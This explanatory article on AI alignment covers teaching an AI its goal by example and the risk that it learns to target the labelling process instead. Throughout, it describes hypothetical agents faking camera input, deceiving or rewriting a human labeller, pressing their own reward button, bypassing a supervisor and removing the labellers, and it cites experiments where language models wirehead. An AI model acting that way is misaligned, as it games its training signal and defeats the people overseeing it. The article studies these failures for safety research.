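# Defining an AI's goal by pointing at examples, and the risk that it learns to make people label things

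## What does it mean to give an AI its goal by pointing at examples?

An AI system that plans its own actions needs a standard for deciding which outcomes to bring about. Its designers can write that standard down as a rule, or they can show the system examples of outcomes, each marked good or bad, and leave it to work out what the good ones have in common. Teaching by example is attractive in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because people only have to recognise a good outcome.

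But the examples share more than one property. Every photograph in a set might show a well-built bridge, but every one is also a photograph that a person chose and labelled "good". A learner that knows enough about people could take its goal to be whatever makes people apply the label. This is the labelling hypothesis. The alternative is the intended concept, which is what the people who chose the examples wanted to convey.

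### Why people would point at all

Pointing at examples is a way to give an AI a goal that people can't put into words. In 2018, Charlie Steiner, who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, compared human values to hearing. People hear well but can't write down the frequency spectrum of the sounds they hear, and in his view they likewise have values they can't describe. A programmer trying to write instructions for "satisfy human values" would therefore have no description to work from.

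Small goals raise the same difficulty. Almost anyone can pick the strawberries out of a bowl of mixed fruit, but a test that a computer could run would have to specify color, size and shape. Any such test would reject some unusual strawberries and accept a convincing wax one. The person who wrote the test would spot both mistakes on sight, because they know more about what strawberries look like than the test captures.

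Two people with no common language can still communicate a lot by pointing. Steiner hoped that an AI with a comprehensive model of the world could treat a few examples the same way, as a hint about something it could already represent.

### Defining by rule, by list and by pointing

In his essay *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguishes between kinds of definition. An intensional definition explains a concept through other concepts, such as defining bachelors as unmarried males. An extensional definition lists all the members of a set, such as the countries of the European Union. An ostensive definition points out some examples and lets the viewer generalise from them. Children learn "dog" largely this way, and Armstrong observes that the definition they pick up often serves them into adulthood.

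A complete list leaves nothing for the learner to fill in. Anyone with the list of EU countries can check whether a new name is on it. But someone shown six photographs of dogs needs a rule to decide whether a seventh animal is a dog, and many rules fit the photographs. The labelling hypothesis is one of those rules, so it is a risk for ostensive definitions but not for complete lists.

Writers on alignment often use "extensional" for both kinds of definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does this in *Extensions and Intensions* when he explains "red" by pointing to a stop sign, a red shirt, a traffic light and some blood. Steiner followed this usage when he described training examples as an extensional definition of satisfying human values. So did a reader who replied to Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), the post that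 prompted Steiner's thinking. They all mean what Armstrong calls ostensive definition, and his term is better because nobody in this debate proposes to list every good outcome.

Yudkowsky adds that a strict teacher would also point to the sky and say "No." In machine learning, this is a negative example, a case that people show the learner and label as outside the category. Negative examples narrow down the possible rules, and designers use them whenever a learner has picked up the wrong one.

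Armstrong also describes a distinction, which is weaker than a definition. It only has to separate a category's members from non-members among the objects one expects to encounter. Let Ω be the set of all possible objects, E the subset one expects to encounter, and D a category such as dogs. The distinction for D in E is the function on E that returns 1 for members of D and 0 for everything else. Two categories with the same members in E therefore have the same distinction in E, however much they differ in the rest of Ω.

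Armstrong illustrates this with the old story about Plato, who supposedly defined humans as featherless bipeds. Diogenes plucked a chicken and presented it as Plato's man, so Plato added "with broad flat nails" to the definition. On Armstrong's reading, the original definition worked well enough for the creatures of Athens, but Diogenes made something outside that range. Plato immediately ruled out the chicken, using a concept of a human that his definition had never contained, and only then amended the definition.

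A machine that learns only the formula has no such concept to fall back on. (Armstrong's work on getting machines to extend the concept rather than the test is called concept extrapolation.) If people have labelled every training example correctly, "strawberry" and "thing that people label a strawberry" match the same examples, so checking against those examples cannot distinguish the two.

### A toy design

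Steiner illustrated the hope with an imaginary AI that has three parts. The first is a world-model, which learns from unlabelled observations how the AI's surroundings work and predicts what will happen in them. The second is a goal classifier. People give it a few labelled examples, it looks for what the positive ones have in common, and it then classifies any situation it is given. The third is a planner, which searches for actions that the world-model predicts will lead to situations the classifier accepts.

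A few labels might be enough because the AI forms concepts before it sees any labels. Suppose the task is to build good bridges. By the time anybody shows the AI a labelled bridge, it has already explored its environment at length and formed its own high-level concepts, perhaps including something close to "structure that carries traffic across a gap". It then only has to use the labels to pick out one of these concepts, rather than to learn a new one from raw pixels.

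Steiner presented the design as one that would fail, and said in 2018 that nobody yet knew how to build its parts. Real systems also do not always have such distinct parts. A neural network trained by rewarding its actions may have no separate component that represents the goal. The toy design is still useful for locating errors, because if the world-model predicts well and the planner plans well, a bad result must come from what the classifier learned.

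Some of the errors Steiner expected are ordinary. An image recogniser may treat grass as part of being a dog, or rely on the texture of fur instead of learning the animal's outline. A goal classifier could similarly miss features that matter to people or include ones that don't. The AI might also categorise the world differently from its teachers, so that the examples resemble one another most in some respect that no person had thought of. More data and a better world-model both help with these errors, though Steiner didn't think either was guaranteed to fix them.

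A better world-model will stop an AI from confusing dogs with grass, but it also makes the labelling hypothesis easier to find, because the AI better understands the people who took the photos. People did pick the training examples, so an AI that concludes this has the facts right. Steiner noted that anyone relying on this design is therefore hoping the AI is not clever enough to find the true explanation of its training set.

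### A strawberry on a pedestal

Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many of them on alignment, gives a simple example in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. People want an AI to get a strawberry onto the pedestal in front of its webcam, a task a person could do by going to the supermarket.

Two people teach the AI. User1 chooses objects, some of them strawberries and some not, and places them on the pedestal in front of the webcam. User2 watches and presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry there, which marks the case as a positive example. Arbital uses two people to separate the causal roles of choosing the object and judging it, which a single teacher would blur together. After training, the AI can bring its own objects into the room, and User2 may keep pressing her button.

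The task is deliberately narrow. The AI does not need to understand human values in general or foresee every side effect of fetching fruit. Everyone involved knows what a strawberry is, at least when nobody is trying to deceive them. If pointing fails even here, a vague or philosophically contested goal can hardly be the cause.

The AI receives a grid of pixels from the webcam and a record of button presses, but not the strawberry itself. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, separates two lessons the AI could draw from this data. One is that this arrangement of pixels is a strawberry. The other, which the teachers intend, is that something in the room that caused the pixels is a strawberry. An AI that learns the first lesson can reach its goal by holding a picture of a strawberry up to its own webcam. The same ambiguity arises if the goal is to cure cancer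 and the teachers show the AI healthy patients, because the AI receives those examples as pixels too.

### The trouble with goals about images

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had already described this failure for simpler agents in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined an agent whose observations pass through a "delusion box", which the agent can program to replace those observations with any it prefers. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would use it, because the agent's reward passes through the box along with everything else it observes. An agent that sought only knowledge would leave the box alone, because observations it made up itself would teach it nothing.

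Daniel Dewey drew a related conclusion the same year in *Learning What to Value*. He argued that an agent built to maximise reward pursues the reward itself rather than what its designers meant it to represent. He proposed instead agents that score each possible future with a rule called a utility function.

Demski discusses both kinds of agent in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. A standard reinforcement learner predicts the reward it will get and acts to increase it, so it has a reason to interfere with whatever supplies the reward. Alignment researchers call this wireheading, which means raising the signal that measures success instead of achieving what the signal was meant to measure. An agent of Dewey's type judges each plan by its current utility function, so it gains nothing from a plan that would corrupt that function later.

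That removes one reason to cheat but not another. In Demski's example, designers train a large neural network on pictures to tell successful bridge-building from everything else, then use its outputs to drive the system. If the network classifies camera images, even an agent that evaluates plans by its present standards will rate playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera as an excellent plan, because the present network would classify the predicted images as successful bridge-building.

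An obvious response is to add negative examples. The designers could put a television in front of the camera, play footage that looks just like one of the positive examples, and label the result "not a bridge". The network can learn to reject that trick, but the designers would also need examples in advance for printed photographs, scale models, edited memory files and devices nobody has invented yet. Demski stresses that the classifier stops changing when training ends, while the rest of the system keeps learning and gets better at finding loopholes. He compares adding negative examples to punishing a reinforcement learner for each attempt to tamper with its reward circuit, which also requires the designers to know every form of tampering beforehand.

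### Moving the goal into the world-model

Bill Hibbard proposed a more general repair in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). His agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has observed, and then computes utility from the model. Suppose *o* is the camera images, *s* is the state of the world that the agent infers, and *C* is the rule for deciding whether the goal is met. Hibbard's agent chooses actions that raise the expected value of *C(s)*, whereas the older kind of agent uses *C(o)*.

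With this change, the agent gains nothing by playing the video. If it plans to play one, its world-model must represent that plan, including the screen, the recording and the empty riverbank. The images would look right, but *C* no longer takes images as its input. Hibbard still needed designers to specify in advance what the agent should look for in its model, which brings back the problem of writing the goal down. Demski's version, model-utility learning, uses examples instead. The AI builds its world-model by trying to predict well, without using any goals. Separately, it learns a classifier that takes the state of the model as input, from many labelled cases of bridges being built and not being built. Steiner's toy AI is set up the same way.

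The television set is now a much more informative negative example. To a classifier of images, the footage and the real construction can look identical once the screen fills the view, so the only clue is how the screen got there. To a classifier of modelled situations, the two cases are plainly different, because one contains a bridge and the other contains a television. Demski thinks it is reasonable to expect that such an AI would reject a trick that no training example had covered, and would do so for the right reason, which is that the plan does not involve physically building a bridge.

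He says the arrangement has a second advantage. An AI that keeps learning may come to describe the world in new terms, as physicists did when they replaced solid matter with atoms, and a goal stated in the old terms may then refer to nothing. Alignment researchers call this an ontological crisis. Under model-utility learning, the AI keeps the original examples and, whenever its model of the world changes, retrains the classifier until it labels them correctly again, so no one has to collect new labels.

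A commenter under the post doubted that the repair was so complete. A camera receiving certain images is itself a physical event that a good world-model will include, so the classifier could still learn "the camera receives bridge-like images" as the goal. The commenter is right that moving the classifier makes a goal about bridges possible but not inevitable. However, the television examples count against the camera reading as a whole, because in each of them the camera receives bridge-like images and the label is negative.

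Yudkowsky described what a small but convincing demonstration would need. The program must have a causal model of its surroundings and be able to form concepts at any level of that model, from raw sense data to distant causes. It must also be able to learn a goal, pursue it, and fake its own sensory input. The demonstration succeeds if the program pursues the real object even when it could fake the input instead. He called this a toy version of the problem and still expected it to be hard. *Half-baked idea*, a later forum post, treats learning such "environmental goals" as a large open part of alignment and lists several other names for the same cluster of questions, including the pointers problem and eliciting latent knowledge.

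### What the move leaves unsolved

Even when the AI's goal is about the world, its labels still come from people who see only part of it. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that tries to find out what someone wants by showing them pictures from two possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one of the worlds, a genocide is quietly under way in an obscure country. The person would much prefer the other world, but the pictures don't draw attention to the killing, so the person ranks the two about equally. User2 is in the same position on a smaller scale. She cares about strawberries, but she presses the button based on what she can see.

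A world-model detailed enough to contain strawberries and bridges may also contain User2, her eyesight and her button. The classifier can then use her reactions as a category, just as it can use strawberries. Demski concluded that this undermines the guarantee. A person labeled every training example, so the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "what humans label as building bridges" will always fit the examples at least as well as the real concept does.

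The worry predates 2018. Yudkowsky's April 2016 page already refers readers to Arbital's strawberry example, in which the AI might aim at User2's judgement instead of at fruit. Demski and Steiner added a design that dealt with the video and the television set but still had the same problem. Neither claimed to have proved a theorem about it, and Demski later included his post in *Alternate Alignment Ideas* (2019), a collection he introduced as brainstorming.

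Demski also used "what humans label" narrowly, to mean the particular situations that people had recorded and labelled for this one system. He said explicitly that he did not mean whatever people would label, but the reader who replied to him took the wider meaning. The reader argued that an AI with a good model of the world can learn the category of things that cause a person to include them among the examples, and can then "create stimuli that would hack your brain if you were alive to see them". Hacking a brain here means finding a sight or sound that gets a "yes" from a person by exploiting some quirk of perception or judgement, even though there is no bridge. Because the category depends on what a person would do on seeing the thing, the AI could satisfy it with an object that nobody ever looks at.

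## Why would the labelling process fit the examples better than the thing being labelled?

Demski pointed out that the labelling hypothesis fits the examples at least as well as the intended concept does. The two fit equally well if the labeller never makes mistakes. If her mistakes follow a pattern, the labelling hypothesis fits better, because a rule about her labelling can predict mistakes that a rule about strawberries can't.

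### From the farm to the button

Arbital traces each positive label in the strawberry example back through a chain of causes:

strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 takes it to the pedestal → strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 classifies it → User2 presses the button

The causal chain runs from the farm, upstream, to the button, downstream. The teachers want the AI to aim at the strawberry on the pedestal, but the label it receives is the button press. Rules based on several points along the chain could match the labels. Arbital's candidates include objects that come from strawberry farms, objects that make User2 think she sees a strawberry, and any chain of events that ends with the button going down.

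If a strawberry's shape affects whether User2 presses the button, then a rule that correctly predicts her presses already includes the effect of the shape. But you can't tell from the strawberry that User2 is tired or that her finger is about to slip, so a rule based only on the strawberry misses those causes. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, states the general point. If the strawberry affects the button only through User2's judgement, then knowing her judgement tells you at least as much about the button as knowing about the strawberry does.

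In Arbital's example of a mistake, User2 slips on a banana peel in the control room and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, so the AI's records contain a scarf marked as a positive example. Facts about strawberries or farms don't explain this label, and neither do User2's opinions, because she never thought the scarf was a strawberry. To predict it, the AI needs a rule about what can press the button, including a person falling. Arbital concludes that for an AI that understands enough of the chain, the most accurate rule will always be "whatever makes the positive-instance button be pressed".

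One scarf is weak evidence, though, because treating a single odd label as noise is simpler than adding a theory of banana peels to explain it. How much the mistakes matter depends on how many there are and whether the learner can predict them.

### When every label is right

If User2 never makes a mistake, her labels fit both hypotheses equally well, however many she adds. Which hypothesis the learner favours then depends on its prior, the probability it assigns to each one before seeing any labels.

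Priors usually favor simpler hypotheses, and one way to measure simplicity is to count the bits needed to write a hypothesis down. In the standard version, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability. A hypothesis that is 10 bits longer than another therefore starts out about a thousand times less likely.

*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* gives a reason why people's opinions about a thing might be simpler to learn than the thing itself, in a task more ambitious than identifying strawberries. An AI watches video of recent events and learns to answer questions such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight, using people's answers as its training data. To answer well, it needs a detailed model of the world, and that model will include the people who write the answers. The AI could either translate what the model contains into plain language or look up what those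 people would write. Translating requires many rules about what words mean, whereas the lookup only has to point at something the model already represents.

In the post's invented example, both methods need a world-model that takes a trillion bits. Honest translation takes another 10,000 bits, and predicting the human answer takes another 1,000. The labelling hypothesis therefore needs 9,000 fewer bits, even if the people labelling make no mistakes.

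*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* adds that the saving is largest when an AI's main job already requires it to predict people, because it can reuse the same machinery. A commenter under that post pointed out that a question answered in text usually has many correct answers that differ only in wording, and the AI has to produce the one a person would have chosen. So the AI has to learn how its labellers think even if everything they write is true. A button press reveals much less about the labeller, since there is only one way to press it.

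Strawberries may also be easy to point at. Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, imagined teaching words to an ancient Roman. A computer program that recognised horses might be very long, but you could get the Roman to pick them out with some gestures and broken Latin, because he already has the concept and only needs to know which one you mean. Potassium-40 would take far more explaining, even though it is physically much simpler than a horse. Steiner wanted an AI that resembled the Roman, with short codes for the concepts people find obvious and long codes for alien ones.

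With perfect labels, an AI like that would probably settle on strawberries. Steiner worried that a good prior helps only until another hypothesis reliably fits the data better. He thought "the things the humans would give as examples" fits best.

### When the errors are random

Now suppose User2's finger slips on 2% of the examples, and the AI can't observe anything that would predict when. The labelling hypothesis includes her finger, but it still can't predict the slips, so both hypotheses have to treat the wrong labels as noise and lose the same amount of accuracy. If the labelling hypothesis takes more bits to state, it starts out less likely than the other hypothesis and stays less likely however many labels arrive.

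Machine learning works well despite this kind of error. Neural networks can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the right digit is slightly more common than any particular wrong one. Anyone who expects human mistakes to stop a model from learning what was intended therefore has to show that those mistakes are of a different kind.

Whether a labelling error looks random depends on what the learner knows. Arbital's AI has a webcam pointed at a pedestal. If it can observe nothing else, it can't see the banana peel, and the scarf's label looks like noise. With a second camera in the control room, it could learn that odd labels tend to follow when there is something slippery on the floor. Some of User2's errors would then be predictable, even though she makes them no more often.

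### When the errors follow a pattern

Deceptive objects are a more serious source of error than banana peels. If User1 sometimes puts a convincing wax strawberry on the pedestal, User2 will press the button each time, for the same reason. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes Yudkowsky's claim that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If an error is compactly describable, a learner needs few bits to account for it.

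Such errors add up quickly, as a short calculation shows. A learner can score each hypothesis by adding two numbers, both in bits. The first is the length of the hypothesis. The second is −log₂ of the probability that the hypothesis gave to each label, summed over all the labels. This sum is larger when the hypothesis made the labels less likely. The hypothesis with the lower total is more probable given the labels.

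Say that 2% of User2's labels are wrong. The strawberry hypothesis can't tell which, so the best it can do is to expect 2% noise. Each correct label then costs it 0.029 bits, because it gave that label a probability of 0.98. Each wrong label costs 5.64 bits. The average cost per label is

H(0.02) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.141 bits.

Suppose the labelling hypothesis predicts every label, including the mistakes, so it needs no bits to encode them, but it takes 1,000 more bits to state than the strawberry hypothesis. The strawberry hypothesis needs about 0.141 bits to encode each label, so the labelling hypothesis gives the shorter total description after 1,000 ÷ 0.141, or about 7,070 labels. About 141 of those labels are mistakes.

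The 1,000 bits would have to describe User2 more or less from scratch. An AI whose world-model already contains her only has to point to her, as in the question-answering example. If pointing takes 50 extra bits, the labelling hypothesis overtakes the intended one after about 354 labels, about seven of them wrong.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Cost per label of treating them as noise | Labels needed to make up 1,000 bits | Labels needed to make up 50 bits |
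|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.045 bits | about 22,000 | about 1,100 |
| 2% | 0.141 bits | about 7,070 | about 354 |
| 10% | 0.469 bits | about 2,130 | about 107 |

More careful labelling delays the point at which the labelling process fits the examples better than the thing being labelled, but doesn't prevent it. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.5% roughly triples the number of labels needed to reach that point, and a large training set may contain far more than that.

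These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how many bits it takes to describe a labeller or to point to one. The calculation also assumes a constant error rate and a learner that weighs the two hypotheses as an ideal reasoner would. Training a neural network instead adjusts many numbers step by step and may never compare the two hypotheses. The most generous assumption is that the labelling hypothesis predicts every error. If it predicts only half of them and the rest are noise, it saves about 0.061 bits a label instead of 0.141 and needs about 16,450 labels to make up 1,000 bits.

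*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* concludes that if people keep collecting data, sometimes make mistakes and do nothing clever about them, training will end up at a model that predicts the labellers, however strongly the learner was initially biased against it. This is true when the errors have a pattern the learner can find, but random errors would not overcome the bias.

### Why the problem may appear late

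The same calculation suggests that an AI could pass its early tests and change its goal later. Take a fixed set of 500 labels, ten of them wrong in predictable ways. The strawberry hypothesis needs about 71 bits in total to treat those ten as noise. While the AI knows little about people, the labelling hypothesis needs an extra 1,000 bits to specify User2, so it is far less probable. Later the AI learns enough about User2 to specify her in only 50 bits. The labelling hypothesis is then about 21 bits shorter than the strawberry hypothesis, which makes it more than a million times as probable, even though no label has been added or changed.

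This can happen only if the AI re-examines its old examples using its new knowledge. Demski's model-utility learning does this by design whenever it retrains the classifier, and each retraining is another chance for the classifier to learn User2. A classifier that designers train once and then freeze avoids this problem, but it loses the protection that retraining was meant to provide.

Arbital describes this as a possible "context disaster", its term for a design that works during development but fails in use because the circumstances have changed. Here, the AI's own understanding changes. If it understands only strawberries while people are testing it, it will fetch strawberries in the tests. Steiner likewise expected the problem to stay hidden until the AI was very smart and operating outside the conditions of its training. Good behavior in early tests is therefore weak evidence that this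 error is absent, though it is better evidence against cruder errors, such as looking for anything red.

### Asking the button

An AI that is unsure which goal its teachers meant could try to find out by experiment. Suppose the goal could be either real strawberries or things User2 takes for strawberries. The AI makes a realistic plastic strawberry and puts it on the pedestal. User2 mistakes it for a real one and presses the button, so the AI records a positive example that isn't a strawberry.

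The AI could then test whether User2's opinion matters at all, or only the button. It presses the button itself while User2 can see that the pedestal is empty, and the records show another positive example. In each experiment, the result supports the cause that comes later in the causal chain.

Adding a supervisor doesn't obviously help. In a hypothetical from Arbital, a User3 watches the room and presses an override button when the strawberry is a fake. But the override is a second button at the end of a slightly longer causal chain, and a capable AI could model User3 too and fool or bypass her.

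These experiments go wrong because the AI gets its answers through User2 and the button, and it is interfering with them. The teachers meant the button to give information about strawberries, which it does only while the AI leaves both alone. The AI has therefore learned something true about what makes the button go down without learning what the teachers meant.

### The message and what it refers to

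Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, generalised this argument to agents that learn their goal from what they observe. People send such an agent a large reward to tell it that something in the world is satisfactory, and it has to work out what. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them. According to the paper, "no observation can refute that".

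Michael Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between zero and one that always accurately measures how good the world is, so nobody has to specify what a good world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and a reinforcement learner receives that number as its reward.

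The agent can still explain its past rewards in two ways. The reward equals the number on the box in what Cohen calls the distal model, and the number the camera captures in the proximal model. The two models have always agreed because nothing has come between the box and the camera. If the agent holds a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, the reward will match the number on the paper, as only the proximal model predicts. No experiment of this sort can favor the distal model, because anything that changes the reward has to do so through the camera.

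The argument depends on six assumptions, and Cohen considers some more secure than others. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. A program that does one narrow job might not need such hypotheses. But Cohen argues that an agent doing varied work in the real world has to learn new tasks as it goes, much as someone given an unfamiliar video game first works out what scores points. This seems reasonable for the agents he has in mind, but it applies only to highly competent agents, and many useful systems may be less capable than that.

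Cohen also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and will run a test when the information is worth having. He has designed an agent that violates this assumption, as a proposal for making such systems safe, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

The most doubtful assumption is that the agent doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model. Cohen accepts that a chess program probably has one. "I get reward when I win at chess" is far simpler than the proximal model, which includes a planet, a computer on it, and a process inside the computer that decides who has won. A rational agent would spend no effort testing that longer theory. But if an agent's work already requires it to understand cameras and computers, it can state the proximal model with little added complexity, just as an AI that already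 understands User2 needs little extra information to point to her.

An interviewer asked whether people could create the bias by holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal, such as a button, to tell it that. The proximal model would then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone is pressing the button", which is a little longer but still fits everything. He thought that enough measures like this might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considered it, and said he would like people to investigate the idea.

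Cohen thinks it very likely that an agent can experiment without giving up much, since a clever agent with many options can usually find a way to do so. He makes an exception for a myopic agent, which cares only about the next few rewards, because even a short experiment uses up much of the time that matters to it.

The remaining two assumptions concern what the agent can do with its conclusion. They are that it has some way to gain lasting control over its reward, and that it would defeat any less capable people who tried to stop it. Even if both were false, the agent could still draw the wrong conclusion about its goal. Cohen suggests deliberately making the first assumption false by sealing the agent in with its human operator and having it seek reward only until the operator leaves.

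The experiments in this argument also need continued rewards after training, since without them the agent has nothing to test against. Cohen answers that if the designers stopped sending rewards, the agent would be of limited use in some settings, because it couldn't learn what a new task required.

### Predicting the labels and pursuing them

So far the argument has been about which hypothesis best predicts the labels or the reward. An AI becomes dangerous in the way Demski and Steiner feared only if it also adopts that hypothesis as its goal. A student who knows the answer key contains a mistake can predict which wrong answer will get full marks without believing that answer is right.

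The strawberry hypothesis lost in the calculation in bits because it treated User2's errors as noise. A fuller version, in which the goal is strawberries and User2 reports them with certain predictable mistakes, also predicts every label, so it avoids the extra 0.141 bits per label. This version needs the same knowledge of User2 as the labelling hypothesis, plus a pointer to strawberries. It may therefore be slightly longer, but any disadvantage doesn't grow with the number of labels.

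An AI that reasoned this way could also interpret its experiments differently. When the reward followed the piece of paper, it could conclude that the paper had corrupted the message and that people still cared about the number on the box. The experiment ruled out only a claim about where the reward signal comes from, so it wouldn't disprove this conclusion, although no observation would prove it.

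Whether an AI can make this distinction depends on its design. Steiner's toy AI can't, because its planner treats the classifier's output as the goal, and the classifier is trained to output the labels. When the classifier gets better at predicting labels, the goal changes automatically. As Steiner describes them, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that something generated the training data and tries to copy it, whereas cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the data came from another agent who knows the true goal, and tries to learn that goal. He hoped for something like the cooperative version for learning from examples, but the AI would first need to know that its teacher was the people and not the whole process that produced the examples. Telling it this would require pointing at the people, which is the original problem again.

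Many current systems lack the toy AI's separate classifier, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that a system shaped by reward need not come to want reward. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a related hope among machine-learning researchers. After seven years of conversations, its author had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expect to find a way to get sufficiently smart models to report what they believe, instead of learning to game the measure used to train them.

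Cohen answered Hear This Idea in terms of the bias towards the distal model. To him, someone who says that a program "just wants to win at chess" is describing an agent convinced that its reward comes from winning. He agrees that such agents can exist, but thinks producing one takes an enormous bias. He also argues that any agent that has to learn its task as it goes must treat some observations as evidence about its goal, and that it can then interfere with those observations. If he is right, his disagreement with Turner is partly about how strong the bias is in the systems people train, which bit counts for an ideal learner can't settle.

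## What would an AI do if it had learned the labelling process as its goal?

If an AI took its goal from the labelling process, what it does would depend on which part of the process it took. Several wrong goals fit the same examples but lead to very different actions. The table compares five of them.

| What the AI has learned to aim for | What it would make or do | Does it need a living labeller? | Would more examples rule it out? |
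|---|---|---|---|
| A spurious feature, such as the grass behind the dog | Dogs on lawns, or perhaps only lawns | No | Usually, once the examples include dogs on sand and carpet |
| Things that look like a strawberry to User2 | A plastic strawberry, placed where User2 will see it | Yes, because she has to look | Not if User2 supplies the labels, though slips of her finger count against it |
| Things that would cause a person to include them among the examples | Whatever stimulus would best win the label, even if nobody sees it | No | Not if the same people keep labelling |
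| The button going down | Press the button, or build something that presses it | No, only a working button | No, because every positive label is a button press |
| The situations that people recorded as training examples for this system | Nothing new, or perhaps copies of the old situations | No | No, because each new example joins the set |

### Spurious features and the labelling hypothesis

An AI can include grass in its concept of a dog because most of the dogs in its example photos happened to be on lawns. Grass is then a spurious feature, meaning that it accompanies the intended concept in the examples but isn't part of it.

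*The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* gives a deliberately contrived case. A distant gamma-ray burst raises the level of carbon-14 throughout the food chain, and people then show an AI some burritos. All of them contain the extra radiation, so the AI learns it as a feature of burritos. By the time the AI has to make its own, the radiation has faded, and no burrito it can make matches what it learned. A more resourceful AI might add the radiation to its burritos itself.

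Further examples can remove spurious features, but often only one at a time. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes an AI that sees a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin and learns to avoid that poison. It may still accept a burrito containing ricin, and if its teachers add an example with ricin, it may still accept one containing radioactive iodine.

The teachers can at least recognise these mistakes once they know what the AI has made. Yudkowsky, in *Edge instantiation*, recalls that Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill all the space it could reach with molecule-sized smiley faces, because smaller faces leave room for more. Anyone who had chosen the original pictures would reject a molecular smiley face if they saw it under a microscope, and the designers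 could then use that face as a negative example.

This correction wouldn't work if the AI had learned the labelling process as its goal. It would make whatever it expected the labellers to accept, so if it predicted them well, showing them the result would just produce another positive label.

A reader of *Stable Pointers to Value II* asked whether the problem was just overfitting, in which a learner fits accidental details of its training data. An AI that learned about piano playing from examples in a green room might take the goal to be playing in a green room, or playing in a room that people would have chosen for its training. One example from a blue room rules out the first goal but not the second, because people chose the blue room too.

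### Winning a label that nobody gives

An AI whose goal is for things to look like strawberries to User2 still needs her there to see them. It might make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool her. Arbital also mentions rewriting her brain so that she takes the object for a strawberry. This AI would therefore have a reason to keep her alive and watching, but not to keep her judgement intact.

The version that Steiner and Demski's reader feared doesn't require anyone to look. Its goal is a disposition, like fragility. A glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it.

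Steiner suggested two things that might satisfy this goal. The first was "marketing examples", which somebody has optimised to be persuasive at the expense of being good. For an AI that learned from bridges, this might be a structure that looks impressive from every angle a labeller would check but can't carry a truck. The second was a series of flashing lights that would have caused the labeller to press the button. A labeller shown the marketing example would believe she was looking at a good bridge, whereas the lights might bypass her judgement altogether and need not resemble a bridge. Finding out whether stimuli this effective exist would require evidence about people.

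If they do exist, the AI could build them in a world without people and fully achieve its goal. It would have no reason to keep the labellers alive, and it would have a reason to get rid of them if they were likely to switch off the display. It would also have no need to deceive or persuade anyone, so people watching it for manipulation might find nothing.

The word "would" leaves open which people the goal refers to. If it means the labellers as they were when they chose the examples, the AI gains nothing by changing their minds later. Warning them about flashing lights wouldn't help either, because the goal depends on how they would have reacted before the warning. If it means whoever is alive now, changing their minds and warning them would both matter.

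The AI must also rely on its own model of these people, since it isn't waiting for a real reaction. A planner that searches for the stimulus with the highest predicted chance of success will tend to pick one whose chance the model overestimates. The AI could then produce an object that no actual person would have accepted, and the error would never show up in a label because nobody would be looking at the object.

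The training examples fit this goal no better than the others that involve the labeller. In every positive example, a person saw the object and pressed the button, so "did cause a label" and "would cause a label" cover the same examples. An AI would need some other reason to learn the hypothetical version. One plausible reason in Steiner's toy design is that the classifier has to evaluate imagined situations while the AI is planning, and nobody sees those situations.

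### Why this differs from wireheading

Wireheading needs a signal that the AI can change. Armstrong adds in *Defining AI wireheading* that the signal must be narrow compared with what it is meant to measure. He imagines an AI whose task is to raise air pressure. If it builds small domes around the world's barometers and pumps air into them, it is wireheading. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it has failed its designers badly, but it isn't wireheading, because it has changed the atmosphere and not just the measurement. Armstrong accepts that there are borderline cases, since the domes could grow until they merged.

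On this definition, an AI that builds a small robot to press User2's button is wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides such behavior into tampering with the function that computes an agent's reward and tampering with the information that function receives. In its example of the second kind, an agent on a grid earns reward for moving diamonds to a goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to what it observes, much as if it had taped pictures of them to its camera lens. A plastic strawberry that fools User2 is similar, because her view of the pedestal is part of the measurement.

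Experiments on language models also suggest that access to the signal matters. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) found that models wirehead when their evaluations of their own work feed into their reward. The experimenters kept the self-evaluation the same across conditions to isolate the effect of controlling the reward.

An AI that builds flashing lights in an empty world controls no signal of this kind. If somebody cuts the cable between User2's button and the computer, an AI that wants button presses to register will try to repair it, but an AI that wants things people would have labelled positively can ignore the cut. The lights would still have made people press the button.

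For this reason, some defences against wireheading don't help if an AI has learned the labelling process as its goal. An agent like Dewey's, which judges plans by its current values, would reject all the cases of wireheading in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*. But it will still build the lights if it has learned to value whatever would get a label.

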